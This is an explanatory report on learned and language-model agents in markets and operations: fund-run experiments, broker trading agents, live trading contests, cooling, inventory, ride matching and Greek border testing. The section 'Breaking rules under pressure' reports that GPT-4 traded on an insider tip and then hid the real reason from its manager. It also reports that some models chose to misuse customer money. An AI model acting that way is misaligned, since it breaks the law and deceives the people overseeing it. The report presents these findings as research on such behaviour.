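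### A run on a sound fund

A bias towards caution can also hurt the programs that have it. In *Ex Machina*, an ECB working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues gave Q-learning programs and language models the same decision, whether to withdraw their money from an investment fund.

The fund has 50 investors, 30 of whom can choose to redeem their share now for 1 or stay. For every 1 it pays out, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, so redemptions hurt those who stay. Each investor who stays receives

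2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

where W is the number who redeem and θ, between 0 and 1, measures how healthy the fund's investments are.

When θ is 0.6, redeeming pays 1. Staying pays 1.2 if nobody redeems, but only 0.79 if the other 29 all do, so everyone staying and everyone redeeming are both stable outcomes. Whatever the others do, redeeming is best when θ is below 0.5 and staying is best when it is above about 0.77.

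The Q-learning investors coordinated almost perfectly, all redeeming when θ was below about 0.56 and all staying invested when it was above. At that threshold, redeeming and staying have the same expected payoff if each of the other investors decides by tossing a coin.

Anand and colleagues then added default risk by making the fund's investments return 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise. The average return was still 2θ, so an investor who cares only about averages should behave as before. But the Q-learning investors now redeemed at values of θ up to about 0.85, even though staying was the better choice above 0.77 whatever the others did.

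Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones too. Suppose θ is 0.8, everyone stays, and an investor correctly estimates that staying pays 1.6 on average. With a learning rate of 0.1, each default multiplies that estimate by 0.9, so five in a row reduce it to 0.94, below the certain 1 from redeeming. The chance of such a run is only about 1 in 3,000, but training lasts 500,000 rounds. The investor then redeems and stops learning about staying, except through random tries, which make up less than 1% of decisions by the end. Its redemption also lowers the payoff for everyone who stays, which lowers their estimates too.

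With a learning rate of 0.01, the same effect would take 47 defaults in a row. When Anand and colleagues tried different learning rates at a θ of 0.8, the investors at first learned to stay and later drifted back towards redeeming. The drift began sooner at higher rates, and the slowest learners were still staying when training ended. Anand and colleagues think slow learning only postpones the problem.

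Making defaults less severe helped more. When the fund paid 0.75 in a default and less in good times, with the average unchanged, the investors stopped redeeming at a θ about 0.2 lower. They no longer redeemed where staying was clearly better.

The language-model investors behaved differently. Anand and colleagues used DeepSeek's R1, a 2025 model that writes out its reasoning, and described the decision to each investor in a separate prompt. Default risk hardly affected the investors' choices, because they calculated the average payoff and did not learn from individual losses. But when θ was between 0.5 and 0.77, they often failed to coordinate. Some expected the other investors to stay and stayed too, while the rest redeemed because they expected the others to play safe or had no particular expectation.

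These investors all received the same prompt. It gave them no reason to prefer one expectation over another, and tiny numerical differences between runs were enough to make their reasoning diverge. They became more predictable when each received a slightly different private estimate of θ. They then reasoned that everyone would redeem below some cut-off, and most of the disagreement disappeared. The experiment used only one model, so newer ones might split differently or not at all.

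Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a summary of the study, call the Q-learning result a "lose-lose" outcome, in contrast to the "win-win" of collusion. Both outcomes have much the same cause, which is that the programs avoid whichever move has more volatile results. Dou and colleagues' speculators raised their profits by avoiding large orders, while the fund's investors lost money by leaving instead of staying.

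In another case, from Yang's own research on currency crises, Q-learning speculators attacked a currency less often than theory predicts, which helped to prevent a crisis. Whether a cautious learning method is harmful therefore depends on what caution does in the particular market.

### What one designer can decide

A designer can choose an agent's inputs, learning rate, discount factor and training market, but none of these choices determines how a market full of agents will behave. A firm that removes the previous price from its agent's state stops that agent from punishing rivals, but the agent may still make the shared mistake. The firm also loses an input that may be useful for legitimate trading.

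Before release, the designer can train several copies of the agent together and check whether their profits exceed the competitive level. Briefly forcing one copy to trade more aggressively, as Dou and colleagues did, shows whether the others punish it. If they don't but profits are still above the competitive level, the designer can lower the learning rate and see whether the profits shrink. This test works best in a simulator, because nobody knows the exact competitive profit on a real exchange.

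Testing against copies is a poor substitute for testing against actual rivals, whose methods are trade secrets. Goldstein notes that researchers have no data on which market participants use which algorithms. Anand and colleagues want supervisors to collect such data, including how firms train their systems. They also recommend safeguards that work whatever kind of AI is trading, such as market-wide trading halts.

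How similar the agents are also affects the results. In Dou and colleagues' main experiments, both speculators used the same algorithm with the same settings. They say this similarity helps collusion but is not necessary for it, and the speculators still earned high profits in many of the tests with different learning rates. Similarity also makes herding more likely, because agents that share a model tend to make the same mistake at the same time. The fund experiment used identical settings for all 30 Q-learning investors, so it probably overstates how many would rush out of a real fund with a mixture of investors.

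Firms can become alike without planning to, for instance by buying from the same supplier. Dou and colleagues compare this to a hub-and-spoke cartel, in which competitors coordinate through a company that deals with all of them. Such a supplier has far more influence over the market than any of its clients, because it may choose the learning method for all of them. It could also train the agents against each other before selling them, which no single client could do.

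## Agents directed by instructions in plain language

A language-model agent makes decisions using a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that can follow written instructions and operate other software. It doesn't need training on a particular market. The user types a mandate, and the model works out which orders to send. Chmiel (2026), in *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived*, reports that at least ten brokers and software vendors connected such agents to live client accounts in the first half of 2026.

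### How a mandate becomes an order

The model produces only text, so it interacts with the market through tools, which are functions that other software runs. When the model writes a request in the right format, the software runs the function and adds the result to the text that the model processes next.

*Trading with your agent*, by the US broker Robinhood, lists ten tools from the first version of the company's product. Seven look up information such as prices and past orders. Of the other three, one simulates an order and returns any warnings, one places orders and one cancels them.

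Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* suggests asking an agent to rebalance a portfolio to 20% in one share and 80% in another. Suppose the account holds $3,000 of the first and $7,000 of the second. A typical run might go like this:

1. The software gives the model its system instructions (standing text from whoever built the app), the user's mandate and a description of each tool.
2. The model requests the account's holdings and the latest prices.
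3. It calculates that the first share should make up $2,000 of the $10,000, so it needs to sell $1,000 of that share and buy $1,000 of the other.
4. It requests a simulation of the sale and checks the warnings.
5. It places the sale, confirms that it has gone through, and then buys.

Nobody wrote this sequence down. Another model might try to buy first and find that the account has no spare cash.

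The agent's state is all the text in the model's context, and its action set is the list of tools. Its policy comes from the model's weights and the instructions, so the user can change the policy by typing another sentence. Unlike Espana and colleagues' execution agent, it has no reward formula for trading, and a trading loss does not change its weights.

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) divides a financial agent into four layers: gathering data, reasoning, forming a strategy, and execution with control. A language model can do most of the work in the first three. The account limits belong to the fourth, and they apply whatever the model writes, as long as separate software enforces them.

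### Who designs what

At least three parties design an agent like this. The model's developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, sets the weights, which determine how the model interprets vague words and which requests it refuses. The broker decides which tools the agent has, which accounts it can see and trade in, and which checks apply to its orders. The user writes the mandate, deposits the money and often picks the model. If the agent runs in an outside app, the app's maker writes the system instructions.

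No single party could fully list which parts of the agent's behaviour are written and which are learned. The broker cannot inspect the weights, and the user usually sees only the mandate and the settings. A developer can also change the agent's behaviour by releasing a new version of the model, even if the broker and the user edit nothing.

The broker's choice of tools, like Byrd's list of moves, affects whether an agent can spoof. Robinhood's ten tools include placing and cancelling orders, which Byrd's unrestricted agent combined to spoof. A small account could hardly move the price of a large company's shares this way. But one of Robinhood's sample mandates is for a portfolio of "little-known tickers", and some of those may trade thinly enough for a modest order to move the price.

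Some users build their own systems instead of using one designed by a broker. In CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That's terrifying*, a hydrologist who had never traded describes using Anthropic's Claude Code to build a system that trades on prediction markets around the clock. Its 50 modules include one that manages risk. The hydrologist described what the system should do, and the model wrote the code. This made the hydrologist responsible for the system's limits as well as its mandate.

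### The products of 2026

Robinhood opened agentic trading on 27 May. As Robinhood (2026) described it, a customer connects an outside agent to a separate account, and the agent can spend only the money in that account. The customer gets a notification for every trade and can disconnect the agent at any time. The agent shows a preview of an order "when appropriate", but the customer can tell it to trade without asking.

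In September, Robinhood (2026) reported that more than 150,000 customers had opened these accounts and that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. That is about 200 uses per account a day, most of them presumably requests for information. Finder, a financial comparison site, later reported about 200,000 customers and $1.6 billion of trading, about $8,000 per customer. The customer figures count accounts opened, so they do not show how many people regularly let an agent trade.

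Robinhood's terms state that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents, and that the customer assumes all risk for their orders. Yet in its launch announcement, the company promises that if a trade looks wrong, support staff can review what the customer asked for and what the agent did. Both can be true if the company keeps records but examines them only when there is a problem. It is less clear how staff would see a request that the customer typed into another company's app.

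*Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the September announcement also introduced agents inside Robinhood's own app, with a choice of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Customers must approve each trade unless they turn this setting off. Robinhood's product page for these agents, *Put institutional power to work*, repeats the disclaimer about control, but it is less convincing here than for outside agents. Robinhood chooses which models to offer, supplies the tools and sets the default for approvals, so it controls much of the design even though it does not control what the model writes.

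Approvals may also be hard to combine with Loops, a planned Robinhood feature that will let an agent repeat a standing instruction around the clock. Loops was still unreleased in November. One of Robinhood's examples is an overnight strategy that looks for opportunities while the customer sleeps. Customers who want such a strategy to trade at night will presumably have to turn approvals off, since they can't approve trades while asleep.

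Public, another US broker, uses the language model mainly before trading starts. A customer describes a task and answers the AI's follow-up questions until the workflow is complete. The customer then reviews the logic and activates it, CFOtech reports. Examples in eCommerceNews include moving spare cash into shares when a balance rises above $20,000, and buying options if a fund tracking the S&P 500 falls more than 1% in the first half hour of trading.

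Public promises in its launch text, carried in FX News Group's *Public introduces AI Agents for portfolios*, that the agent will perform the task "exactly as defined". If so, what runs after activation is close to an ordinary written algorithm that the customer can read beforehand, though the customer still has to notice if the AI misunderstood the request. Public's terms of service also make the customer solely responsible for whether an agent remains suitable as their circumstances change.

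SoFi's Composer similarly follows rules that the customer sets and can test on past data, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, is closer to Robinhood. Customers connect an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT and set spending limits, according to SiliconANGLE's *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (2026). Finder also lists limits on the size of each Coinbase trade, but The Defiant reported at the launch in June that these were still to come.

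| Product | What decides on each order | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood, outside agent | The customer's chosen model | Separate account; approvals not yet available to everyone in November |
| Robinhood, in-app agent | A model from Robinhood's list | Separate account; approvals on by default |
| Public | A workflow the customer has reviewed | Approval of the workflow before it starts |
| Coinbase | The customer's chosen assistant | Spending limits |
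| SoFi Composer | Rules the customer has set | Tests on past data before activation |

These controls protect against different things. A spending limit caps how much money the agent can put at risk, but the agent can still spend all of it badly. Approving each trade can stop a particular mistake if the customer reads the request carefully. But the Mills Review for the UK's FCA warned, in Chmiel's summary, that people who delegate to agents may stop challenging their decisions. Approving a workflow takes effort once, but it works only for tasks the customer can define in advance. In June, Foster and Sherman (2026), two members of the US Congress, asked the SEC which of these safeguards it requires.

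### Keeping the employer's shares below 25%

Even a numerical mandate leaves much of an agent's behaviour unspecified. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, describes a hypothetical executive who gives an AI agent a standing instruction to keep shares in the executive's employer below 25% of the investment portfolio. The agent tracks holdings worth £1 million, including £250,000 in those shares.

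The executive then moves £200,000 of cash to an account that the agent cannot see. The visible portfolio is now worth £800,000, so the same £250,000 of shares makes up 31.25% of it. The agent sells, although the instruction and the share price have not changed. The executive's exposure to the employer has not changed either, because they still own the £200,000.

The mandate does not specify how much to sell. If the proceeds stay in the portfolio, selling £50,000 of shares leaves £200,000 of shares in a portfolio of £800,000, which is 25%. If the proceeds go to the outside account too, the agent has to sell about £66,700 to reach 25%, leaving £183,300 of shares in a portfolio of £733,300. In both cases it has to sell slightly more to get below 25%. Before any cash moved, the shares were worth £250,000, exactly a quarter of the £1 million portfolio, so an agent that took "below" literally would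 already have sold a few.

The broker's account design also affects the result. A Robinhood agent can read all of the customer's accounts with the company but trade in only one. If the employer's shares were in another Robinhood account, the agent could detect the breach but not correct it. Coinbase offers an isolated mode in which an agent cannot see the customer's other holdings, so it could not calculate the percentage for the whole portfolio.

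Mondaq's article applies the example to insider dealing. The executive may have moved the cash for an unrelated reason, but if they knew that next week's results would be bad and moved it to trigger the sale, they may have used inside information without ever typing "sell". The article notes that an ordinary formula-based trading plan has the same weakness. An investigator who checked only whether the mandate had changed would miss this, so the records also need to cover the agent's inputs, including transfers into and out of the accounts it monitors.

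The article contrasts this with a second mandate, "Manage my exposure to my employer prudently", taking into account tax, the need for cash and the rest of the portfolio. Under this mandate, moving the £200,000 might or might not lead to a sale. One model might treat 25% as far too much to hold in one company and sell until 10% was left. Another might wait for the next tax year. Both could give sensible reasons, but the 10% would have come from the first model's training, not from the executive or the broker.

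Anyone who knows which accounts count and where the proceeds go can check the agent's decision under the first mandate with a calculator. Under the second, a tester would have to run the agent many times on the same portfolio, move the cash in half the runs, and compare how often and how much it sold. The result would apply only to that version of the model.

The executive could make the first mandate more precise by naming which accounts to count, the percentage to sell down to and the most the agent may sell in a week. But the more they specify, the less they need a language model. A fixed rule would also sell even when the tax bill made waiting worthwhile. A reasonable compromise is for the model to propose the numbers and the executive to approve them, as Public's customers approve a workflow.

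The vague mandate also makes it more important to control what information the agent can access. With the word "prudently" in its mandate, the agent could sell because of a leaked forecast, which should make no difference to what it sells under the 25% rule. A finance director, for example, might use an AI assistant at work that has access to board papers. Mondaq's article warns that using a separate product for personal investments is not enough if the two share memory, login details or stored data.

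### How much the wording matters

Small changes in instructions can have large effects. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing firms over 300 periods. They used the same kind of simulated market in which Calvano and colleagues had tested Q-learning. If each unit costs 1 to make, competition in that market leads to a price of about 1.47, and a monopolist would charge about 1.92. In every period, each agent received recent prices and profits and the notes it had written for itself earlier.

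Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions. Both told the agents to seek the highest possible long-run profit, and neither told them to collude. The first added that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability, and the second added that undercutting a competitor usually means selling more. The agents charged more than the competitive price in both cases, but they charged substantially more with the first wording than with the second, and their notes showed more concern about starting a price war.

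A manager could easily write either sentence without thinking about competition law. The agents needed no training in this market, whereas Dou and colleagues' Q-learning speculators took at least 20 million periods to settle. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may react differently to these phrases, but a firm can still run the same comparison on its own instructions before using them.

*Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) describes a simulated share market with an order book, in which each trader is a language model with written instructions to act as, for example, a value investor, a momentum trader or a market maker. The models kept to the strategies in their instructions. Together they produced some features of real markets, including bubbles and slow reactions to news.

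This consistency is reassuring for a user with a good strategy, but a model that follows its instructions will also follow bad ones, so the user cannot count on it to correct them. Lopez-Lira also points out that similar prompts could make many agents behave alike and destabilise a market.

The hydrologist in CNA's commentary has a similar fear, because most home-made trading systems rely on the same few models. The worry is reasonable, but a shared model does not guarantee identical trades, as the split among Anand and colleagues' language-model investors showed. Agents are more likely to trade in the same direction when the prompt or the news gives them all the same reason to act.

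### Luck and skill in live contests

Tests on past prices are a poor way to find out whether a language model can trade profitably, because those prices may be in its training data. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) showed in *The Memorization Problem* that models can recall exact economic figures from before their training data ended. A model that "predicts" a crash from that period may be recalling it, a problem that live contests avoid.

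The best-known example is Alpha Arena, run by a company called Nof1. In October 2025, Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures for 17 days. All six had the same instructions and market data.

| Model | Return |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −31% |
| Grok 4 | −45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −57% |
| GPT-5 | −63% |

The six agents lost 28% on average, with a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points. Qwen finished roughly 1.5 standard deviations above the average. The luckiest of six equally skilled traders would typically finish about 1.3 standard deviations above it, so luck alone could easily have produced Qwen's win. The average loss is not strong evidence of poor skill either, because all six agents traded the same few coins in the same weeks, with leverage that magnified their losses.

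Measuring trading skill takes far longer than 17 days. Investors often use the Sharpe ratio, the average yearly return above that of cash divided by the standard deviation of yearly returns. After T years, a trader with a Sharpe ratio of S can expect to beat cash by about S × √T standard errors, and researchers usually want at least 2 before they rule out luck. A Sharpe ratio of 1 is good, but over 17 days it gives only √(17/365), or about 0.2 standard errors. Reaching 2 would take four years, and the developer would have replaced the model several times by then.

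Differences in behaviour show up much sooner. Nof1 reported that some models traded far more often than others, took larger positions or were more willing to bet on falling prices. It also found that the models were sensitive to how it presented the data. In early trials it listed prices from newest to oldest, and several models read them as oldest to newest, even though the prompt stated the order. Reversing the list solved the problem.

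Alpha Arena kept the instructions the same and varied the model. *When Agents Trade* (Qian and colleagues, 2025) varied both, running several agent designs with several models in live share and cryptocurrency markets. How cautiously or aggressively the agents traded depended more on the design around the model than on the model itself. A user who compares only models may therefore overlook the more important choice. The same doubts about luck apply to the study's profit figures.

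### Breaking rules under pressure

Good returns would not show that an agent had followed the law. In a 2023 experiment by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, GPT-4 managed a simulated share portfolio for a firm that badly needed better results. GPT-4 received a tip about an unannounced merger. Management had made clear that it did not accept insider trading, but GPT-4 often traded on the tip and then usually hid the real reason from its manager, without being instructed to do either.

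Later models vary a great deal in similar situations. Biancotti and colleagues (2024), in *Chat Bankman-Fried*, asked several models to play the head of a financial firm who could misuse customers' money to repay the firm's debts. Some models were much more willing to do this than others. Their choices also changed with details in the prompt, such as the expected profit and how strict the regulation was.

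More recent evidence is limited. The only alerts in Nandi and colleagues' test of Claude Sonnet 5.5 were for self-trading, which can happen by accident, so they are a poor guide to what the model would do with an insider tip. A broker could run the insider-trading test on every model it offers and repeat it after each update. Robinhood's customers can choose between models from different developers, but without such tests they have little way of knowing whether their choice affects how well their agent obeys the law.

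## Agents that allocate cooling, stock, rides and medical tests

Outside finance, companies and governments have let learned agents run cooling plants, order stock, match drivers with passengers and choose which travellers to test for disease. The list of written and learned items used for trading agents also applies to these agents, but the results differ. A cooling plant does not compete with the program that controls it, and an agent that allocates rides or medical tests affects people who had no say in its objective.

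### Cooling

In 2016, Google and its AI lab DeepMind built a program that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres. Managers decided whether to follow each recommendation. *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2018) reported savings of around 40% of the energy used for cooling. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reported that operators found the recommendations took too much effort to carry out. By August 2018, the program was controlling several data centres directly.

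Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The program discarded combinations it was unsure about, checked the rest against safety limits that the operators had written, and sent the best one to the data centre, where a separate control system checked it against its own limits. Operators could take over at any time, in which case written rules ran the plant. Energy savings grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months. Gamble and Gao explain that the designers deliberately confined the program to a narrow range of settings and accepted smaller savings as a result.

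DeepMind and Google then worked with Trane, a maker of building controls, on a university cooling plant and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) give a much fuller account of who set what in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. The engineers chose 50 of the 176 available measurements as inputs and let the agent adjust 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. Its reward was the negative of the energy used. Trane and the building managers helped write 59 limits on the settings and 24 on later sensor readings.

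The program could guarantee the 59 limits because it never proposed a setting outside them, but it could only predict the sensor readings. Ten networks each made a prediction, and the program added the standard deviation of their predictions to the average. Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F. If the average prediction is 44.5°F and the standard deviation is 0.3, the total is 44.8 and the program keeps the setting. If the standard deviation is 0.7, the total is 45.2 and the program discards the setting, even though the average is below the limit. From the remaining settings, it usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again penalising disagreement among the networks. In 5% of decisions, it favoured settings on which the networks disagreed, to learn more about them.

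Trane's written rules ran each plant until an operator switched control to the agent. The rules took over again automatically if the agent broke a limit by more than the permitted margin, or if no setting satisfied all the limits. Sometimes no setting did, because the building managers had never had to express their limits as exact inequalities before, and some of the limits conflicted. At other times, the written rules took sensible actions that the agent's limits prohibited. The engineers and Trane had to correct the limits, so a written limit can need as much testing as a learned model.

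For three months at each site, the agent and the written rules controlled the plant on alternate days. Luo and colleagues discarded the two hours after each handover and compared the remaining hours that had similar weather and demand for cooling. The agent used 9% less energy than the written rules at the university and 13% less at the other site. It kept the sensor readings within their limits about as often as the rules did.

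The agent learned to allow for a difference between two temperature sensors. A sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the one on the main water supply, so the agent set the chiller to 47°F to make the main sensor read 45°F, the highest value allowed. This was correct because the limit applied to the main sensor. But if the main sensor had been the faulty one, the water would have been at 47°F, and no check that relied on that sensor would have detected the error.

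It is less clear how widely such agents run today. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists a system for the Canadian telecoms company TELUS and a 15,000-square-metre building in Northern Europe. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the Trane trials as confirmed reinforcement learning but describes them as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. It leaves out Google's data centres because it found no public primary source showing that they used reinforcement learning rather than prediction alone. That seems too strict, since Luo and colleagues say their core algorithm is similar to the data-centre one. In both systems, networks predict the results of each setting and a written procedure picks one, so the disagreement is mostly about what to call reinforcement learning.

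### Stock

*Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that decided how much of each product Amazon should order. The reward for a period is the income from sales minus the cost of new orders. If a shop has 50 units priced at $20, customers want 60, and the shop orders 40 more at $12 each, the reward is 50 × 20 − 40 × 12 = $520. The ten missed sales earn nothing, because most customers who find an item out of stock buy elsewhere.

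The designers assumed that the agent's orders do not affect demand, prices, costs or delivery times. This let them replay Amazon's past records without a problem that arises for trading agents, whose orders would have changed the prices. They also knew the arithmetic that links an order to later stock and cash, so the training program could calculate how a small change in the policy would have changed the total reward and adjust the policy accordingly. A trading agent usually has to discover this by trying different actions.

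The records still understated demand when a product was out of stock, because sales were limited to what the shop had. Madeka and colleagues estimated the missing demand from visits to the product's web page. If 500 visits while the item was in stock led to 25 sales, another 500 visits while it was out of stock suggest about 25 missed sales.

The agent earned 79% as much as a policy with perfect information about the future in a replay of 19 weeks it had not trained on. A standard ordering formula earned 65% and an improved version earned 74%, so the agent's lead shrinks from 14 percentage points to 5 against the better formula. Madeka and colleagues also ran a real trial, which is better evidence. They randomly assigned 10,000 products either to the agent or to Amazon's existing system for 26 weeks. Products under the agent had about 12% less stock, give or take 6 percentage points, with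 no statistically detectable change in revenue. The existing system was still ordering the other products, so Amazon had a working fallback.

Later designers have written more of the policy themselves. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Amazon, builds known features of the best ordering policies into the network. *DeepStock* (2026) reports that by October 2025 a learned agent was managing replenishment for every product on Alibaba's B2C platform, a far larger deployment than Amazon's trial. General-purpose reinforcement learning had produced orders that were hard to interpret, so Alibaba's designers added ideas from inventory theory. One is "base stock", a target level that the shop orders enough to reach. If the target is 100 units and 70 are in the warehouse or on the way, the shop orders 30.

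A buyer can check a target more easily than an unexplained order, but a target doesn't necessarily limit what the agent can do. If the network receives the current stock as an input when it sets the target, it can produce any order by changing the target. The rule excludes some orders only if the designer restricts what the target depends on or how fast it can change.

### Rides

The ride company Lyft combines a hand-written matching program with a learned estimate. Every few seconds, the program scores each possible pair of waiting rider and free driver. It then picks the set of pairs with the highest total score, with no rider or driver in more than one pair. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of why the program considers the pairs together. Driver A is three minutes from Rider 1 and ten from Rider 2, while Driver B is two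 minutes from Rider 1 and five from Rider 2. Sending the nearest driver to Rider 1 leaves Driver A with Rider 2, for a total of 12 minutes, while the opposite assignment takes 8.

Lyft's redesign made the scores depend on what a driver is likely to earn after the trip. A simple version of the score adds the fare to the driver's expected earnings at the destination and subtracts what the driver could expect to earn by waiting. If waiting is worth $22, a $20 trip to a suburb where the driver can then expect $10 scores 20 + 10 − 22 = 8. A $15 trip to a busy airport where the driver can then expect $25 scores 15 + 25 − 22 = 18. The program estimates these future earnings from recent trips and updates the estimates in real time. Lyft began the project during the pandemic, when older records no longer predicted demand well.

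The agent's policy can therefore change within a day, whereas the inventory agent in Amazon's trial had learned from years-old records. Learning can change only the scores, but Lyft's engineers decide which pairs the program may consider, so they can rule out a kind of match by excluding those pairs, whatever the estimates are.

To measure the effect, Lyft switched whole markets back and forth between the old and new methods for weeks. Splitting the drivers in one city into two groups would have given misleading results, because when one method sends a driver away, that driver is no longer available to the other. Azagirre and colleagues report that each year the new method let drivers serve millions more riders and brought in more than $30 million in extra revenue. Lyft adopted it everywhere in 2021. Nearly all the authors worked at Lyft, but an experiment across most of its markets is strong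 evidence of an average gain.

The Lyft result is weaker evidence about who gained. The reward is drivers' earnings, so the program can raise it by favouring trips that end where business is good. A rider going to a quiet neighbourhood may wait longer, even if the average rider waits less. Lyft could check this by comparing waiting times by destination under the two methods.

### Tests at the Greek border

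In the summer of 2020, Greece reopened to tourists with enough COVID-19 tests for about 17% of arriving households. From August to the end of October, a program called Eva chose whom to test at all 40 points of entry. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, describes its goal as finding as many asymptomatic infected travellers as possible. Health officials set the number of tests for each point of entry. After consulting lawyers and epidemiologists, the designers limited Eva's inputs to travellers' origin, age and sex, and left out occupation as too invasive.

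Eva learned how to group travellers and how common infection was in each group. It began with one group per country and split off a region, such as Madrid, when recent results there were unusual. Infections were rare, at about 2 in 1,000 travellers, so a single positive test could make a small group's infection rate look high. Eva therefore combined each group's results with the average for all groups. If the average is given the same weight as 200 tests, a group with one positive in 50 tests gets an estimate of (200 × 0.2% + 50 × 2%) / 250, or about 0.56%, instead of 2%.

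Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues report in *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions* that Eva never separated travellers by age or sex. But it was allowed to, and would have if the data had shown a strong enough pattern. A government that wants to prevent this has to remove age and sex from the inputs.

Testing decisions were fully automatic, but people controlled the more drastic measure of requiring a negative test before travel from a particular country. This requirement cut non-essential travel from that country by about 39%. Eva suggested countries for this requirement, and a government task force and the prime minister's office decided. The designers had considered a fixed threshold, but the officials wanted to be able to weigh other factors.

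### Spending tests to learn

An agent that always tests the group with the highest known infection rate learns nothing about the other groups. Exploration means using some tests on those groups to estimate their infection rates, even though these tests will probably detect fewer infections today.

Suppose Greece has 100 tests a day for ten days and two groups of travellers. In group A, 4% are infected. Group B probably has no infections, but there is a 10% chance that an outbreak has infected 10% of its travellers, so its expected infection rate is 1%. Testing only group A finds 4 infections a day, or 40 in all.

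If 20 of the tests go to group B on the first day, the expected number of infections found that day falls from 4 to 80 × 4% + 20 × 1% = 3.4. If there is an outbreak, the chance that at least one of the 20 tests is positive is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. All the tests can then move to group B for the remaining nine days, where they find 10 infections a day instead of 4, or 54 more in total. The expected gain is therefore 0.1 × 0.88 × 54, or about 4.7 infections, compared with an expected loss of 0.6 on the first day.

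If the results were useful for only one more day, the expected gain would be about 0.5 and exploration would not be worth it. Eva's designers had to consider this because infection rates changed quickly. They discarded results after about two weeks and counted the value of new information for only one day ahead.

Exploration also burdens people who don't decide on it. In the example, moving 20 tests away from group A lets through an average of 0.8 more infected travellers from that group, who may infect the people they meet. The travellers tested in group B have to isolate for a day or two while they wait for results, mainly so that the government can learn about their group. A cooling agent usually wastes only a little electricity when it explores, and when a trading agent's exploration loses money, the loss normally falls on its owner. Some Greek officials at first thought the exploratory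 tests were wasteful, but Bastani and colleagues persuaded them with charts showing how uncertain the estimates were for rarely tested groups.

Delayed results can make a program explore too much. Laboratories took up to two days to return results, and a simple program would have kept testing an uncertain group until the first ones arrived. On data from 1 September 2020, it would have tested more than half of one group with 0.54 infections per 1,000, but only about 30% of another with 2.89. Eva avoided this by counting each pending test as if the expected result had already arrived. That left the estimated infection rate unchanged but reduced the uncertainty, so Eva moved on to other groups. It tested almost everyone in the riskier group and very few in the safer one.

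Bastani and colleagues estimate that in August and September Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers as random testing would have. They calculated this from Eva's own results rather than running a trial. If Eva tested 10% of a group, each infection it found counts as ten among all that group's arrivals. Adding these up gives an estimate of total infections, which is then used to estimate how many random testing would have found. The method works only if every group has some chance of being tested, so Eva's exploratory tests also made this estimate possible.

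Eva found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many infections as methods that selected travellers by their country's published case numbers, death rates or share of positive tests. Nature Asia overstated this advantage when it reported that Eva found nearly twice as many infections as either random testing or restrictions based on such figures. In October, when fewer people travelled and tests were less scarce, Eva's advantage fell to 1.36 times as many infections as random testing and 1.09 to 1.14 times as many as the other methods.

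### Who should get the resource

Eva's figures all measure infections found, which was the government's objective. They don't show whether this was the right basis for sharing out tests. Suppose 1,000 people arrive from each of two countries, with infection rates of 4% and 1%, and there are 100 tests. Using them all on travellers from the first country would find 4 infections on average. Using 50 on each country would find 2.5, but every traveller would then face the same chance of a test and a day in isolation. Data on infections can't settle whether equal treatment is worth missing those 1.5 infections.

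The designer of a trading agent doesn't have to ask who deserves a share of stock, because it goes to whoever offers the best price and the trading firm keeps what it earns. Lyft's reward measures everything in drivers' earnings, which also avoids the question, but a matching program still determines who waits. For tests, housing or hospital beds, somebody has to choose an objective openly.

Designers could let the people affected choose the allocation rule. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, tested this with an investment game for four players. One player received 10 coins a round, and in most versions the other three received fewer. Each player could keep the coins or put some into a shared fund, which grew by 60%. A rule then divided the fund among the players.

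If the richer player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the others have 4 each and contribute everything, the fund grows from 17 to 27.2 coins.

| Rule for dividing the fund | Richer player receives | Each other player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

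Under the last rule, the richer player ends the round with 8.9 coins, including the 5 kept back, and would have done better to contribute nothing. *Deep mechanism design*, a review of this kind of research, also notes that paying in proportion to contributions makes inequality worse, but moving too much to the poorer players discourages the richest one from contributing at all.

Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how people had played, then trained an agent to find the rule that would win the most votes from these simulated players. New groups of people played under the learned rule and a rival, then voted on which to use for the final rounds. The learned rule won 66% of the votes against equal shares, 61% against payment by coins contributed and 54.5% against payment by fraction contributed. It also won 62% against people who had practised for about an hour and earned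 £2 for every vote.

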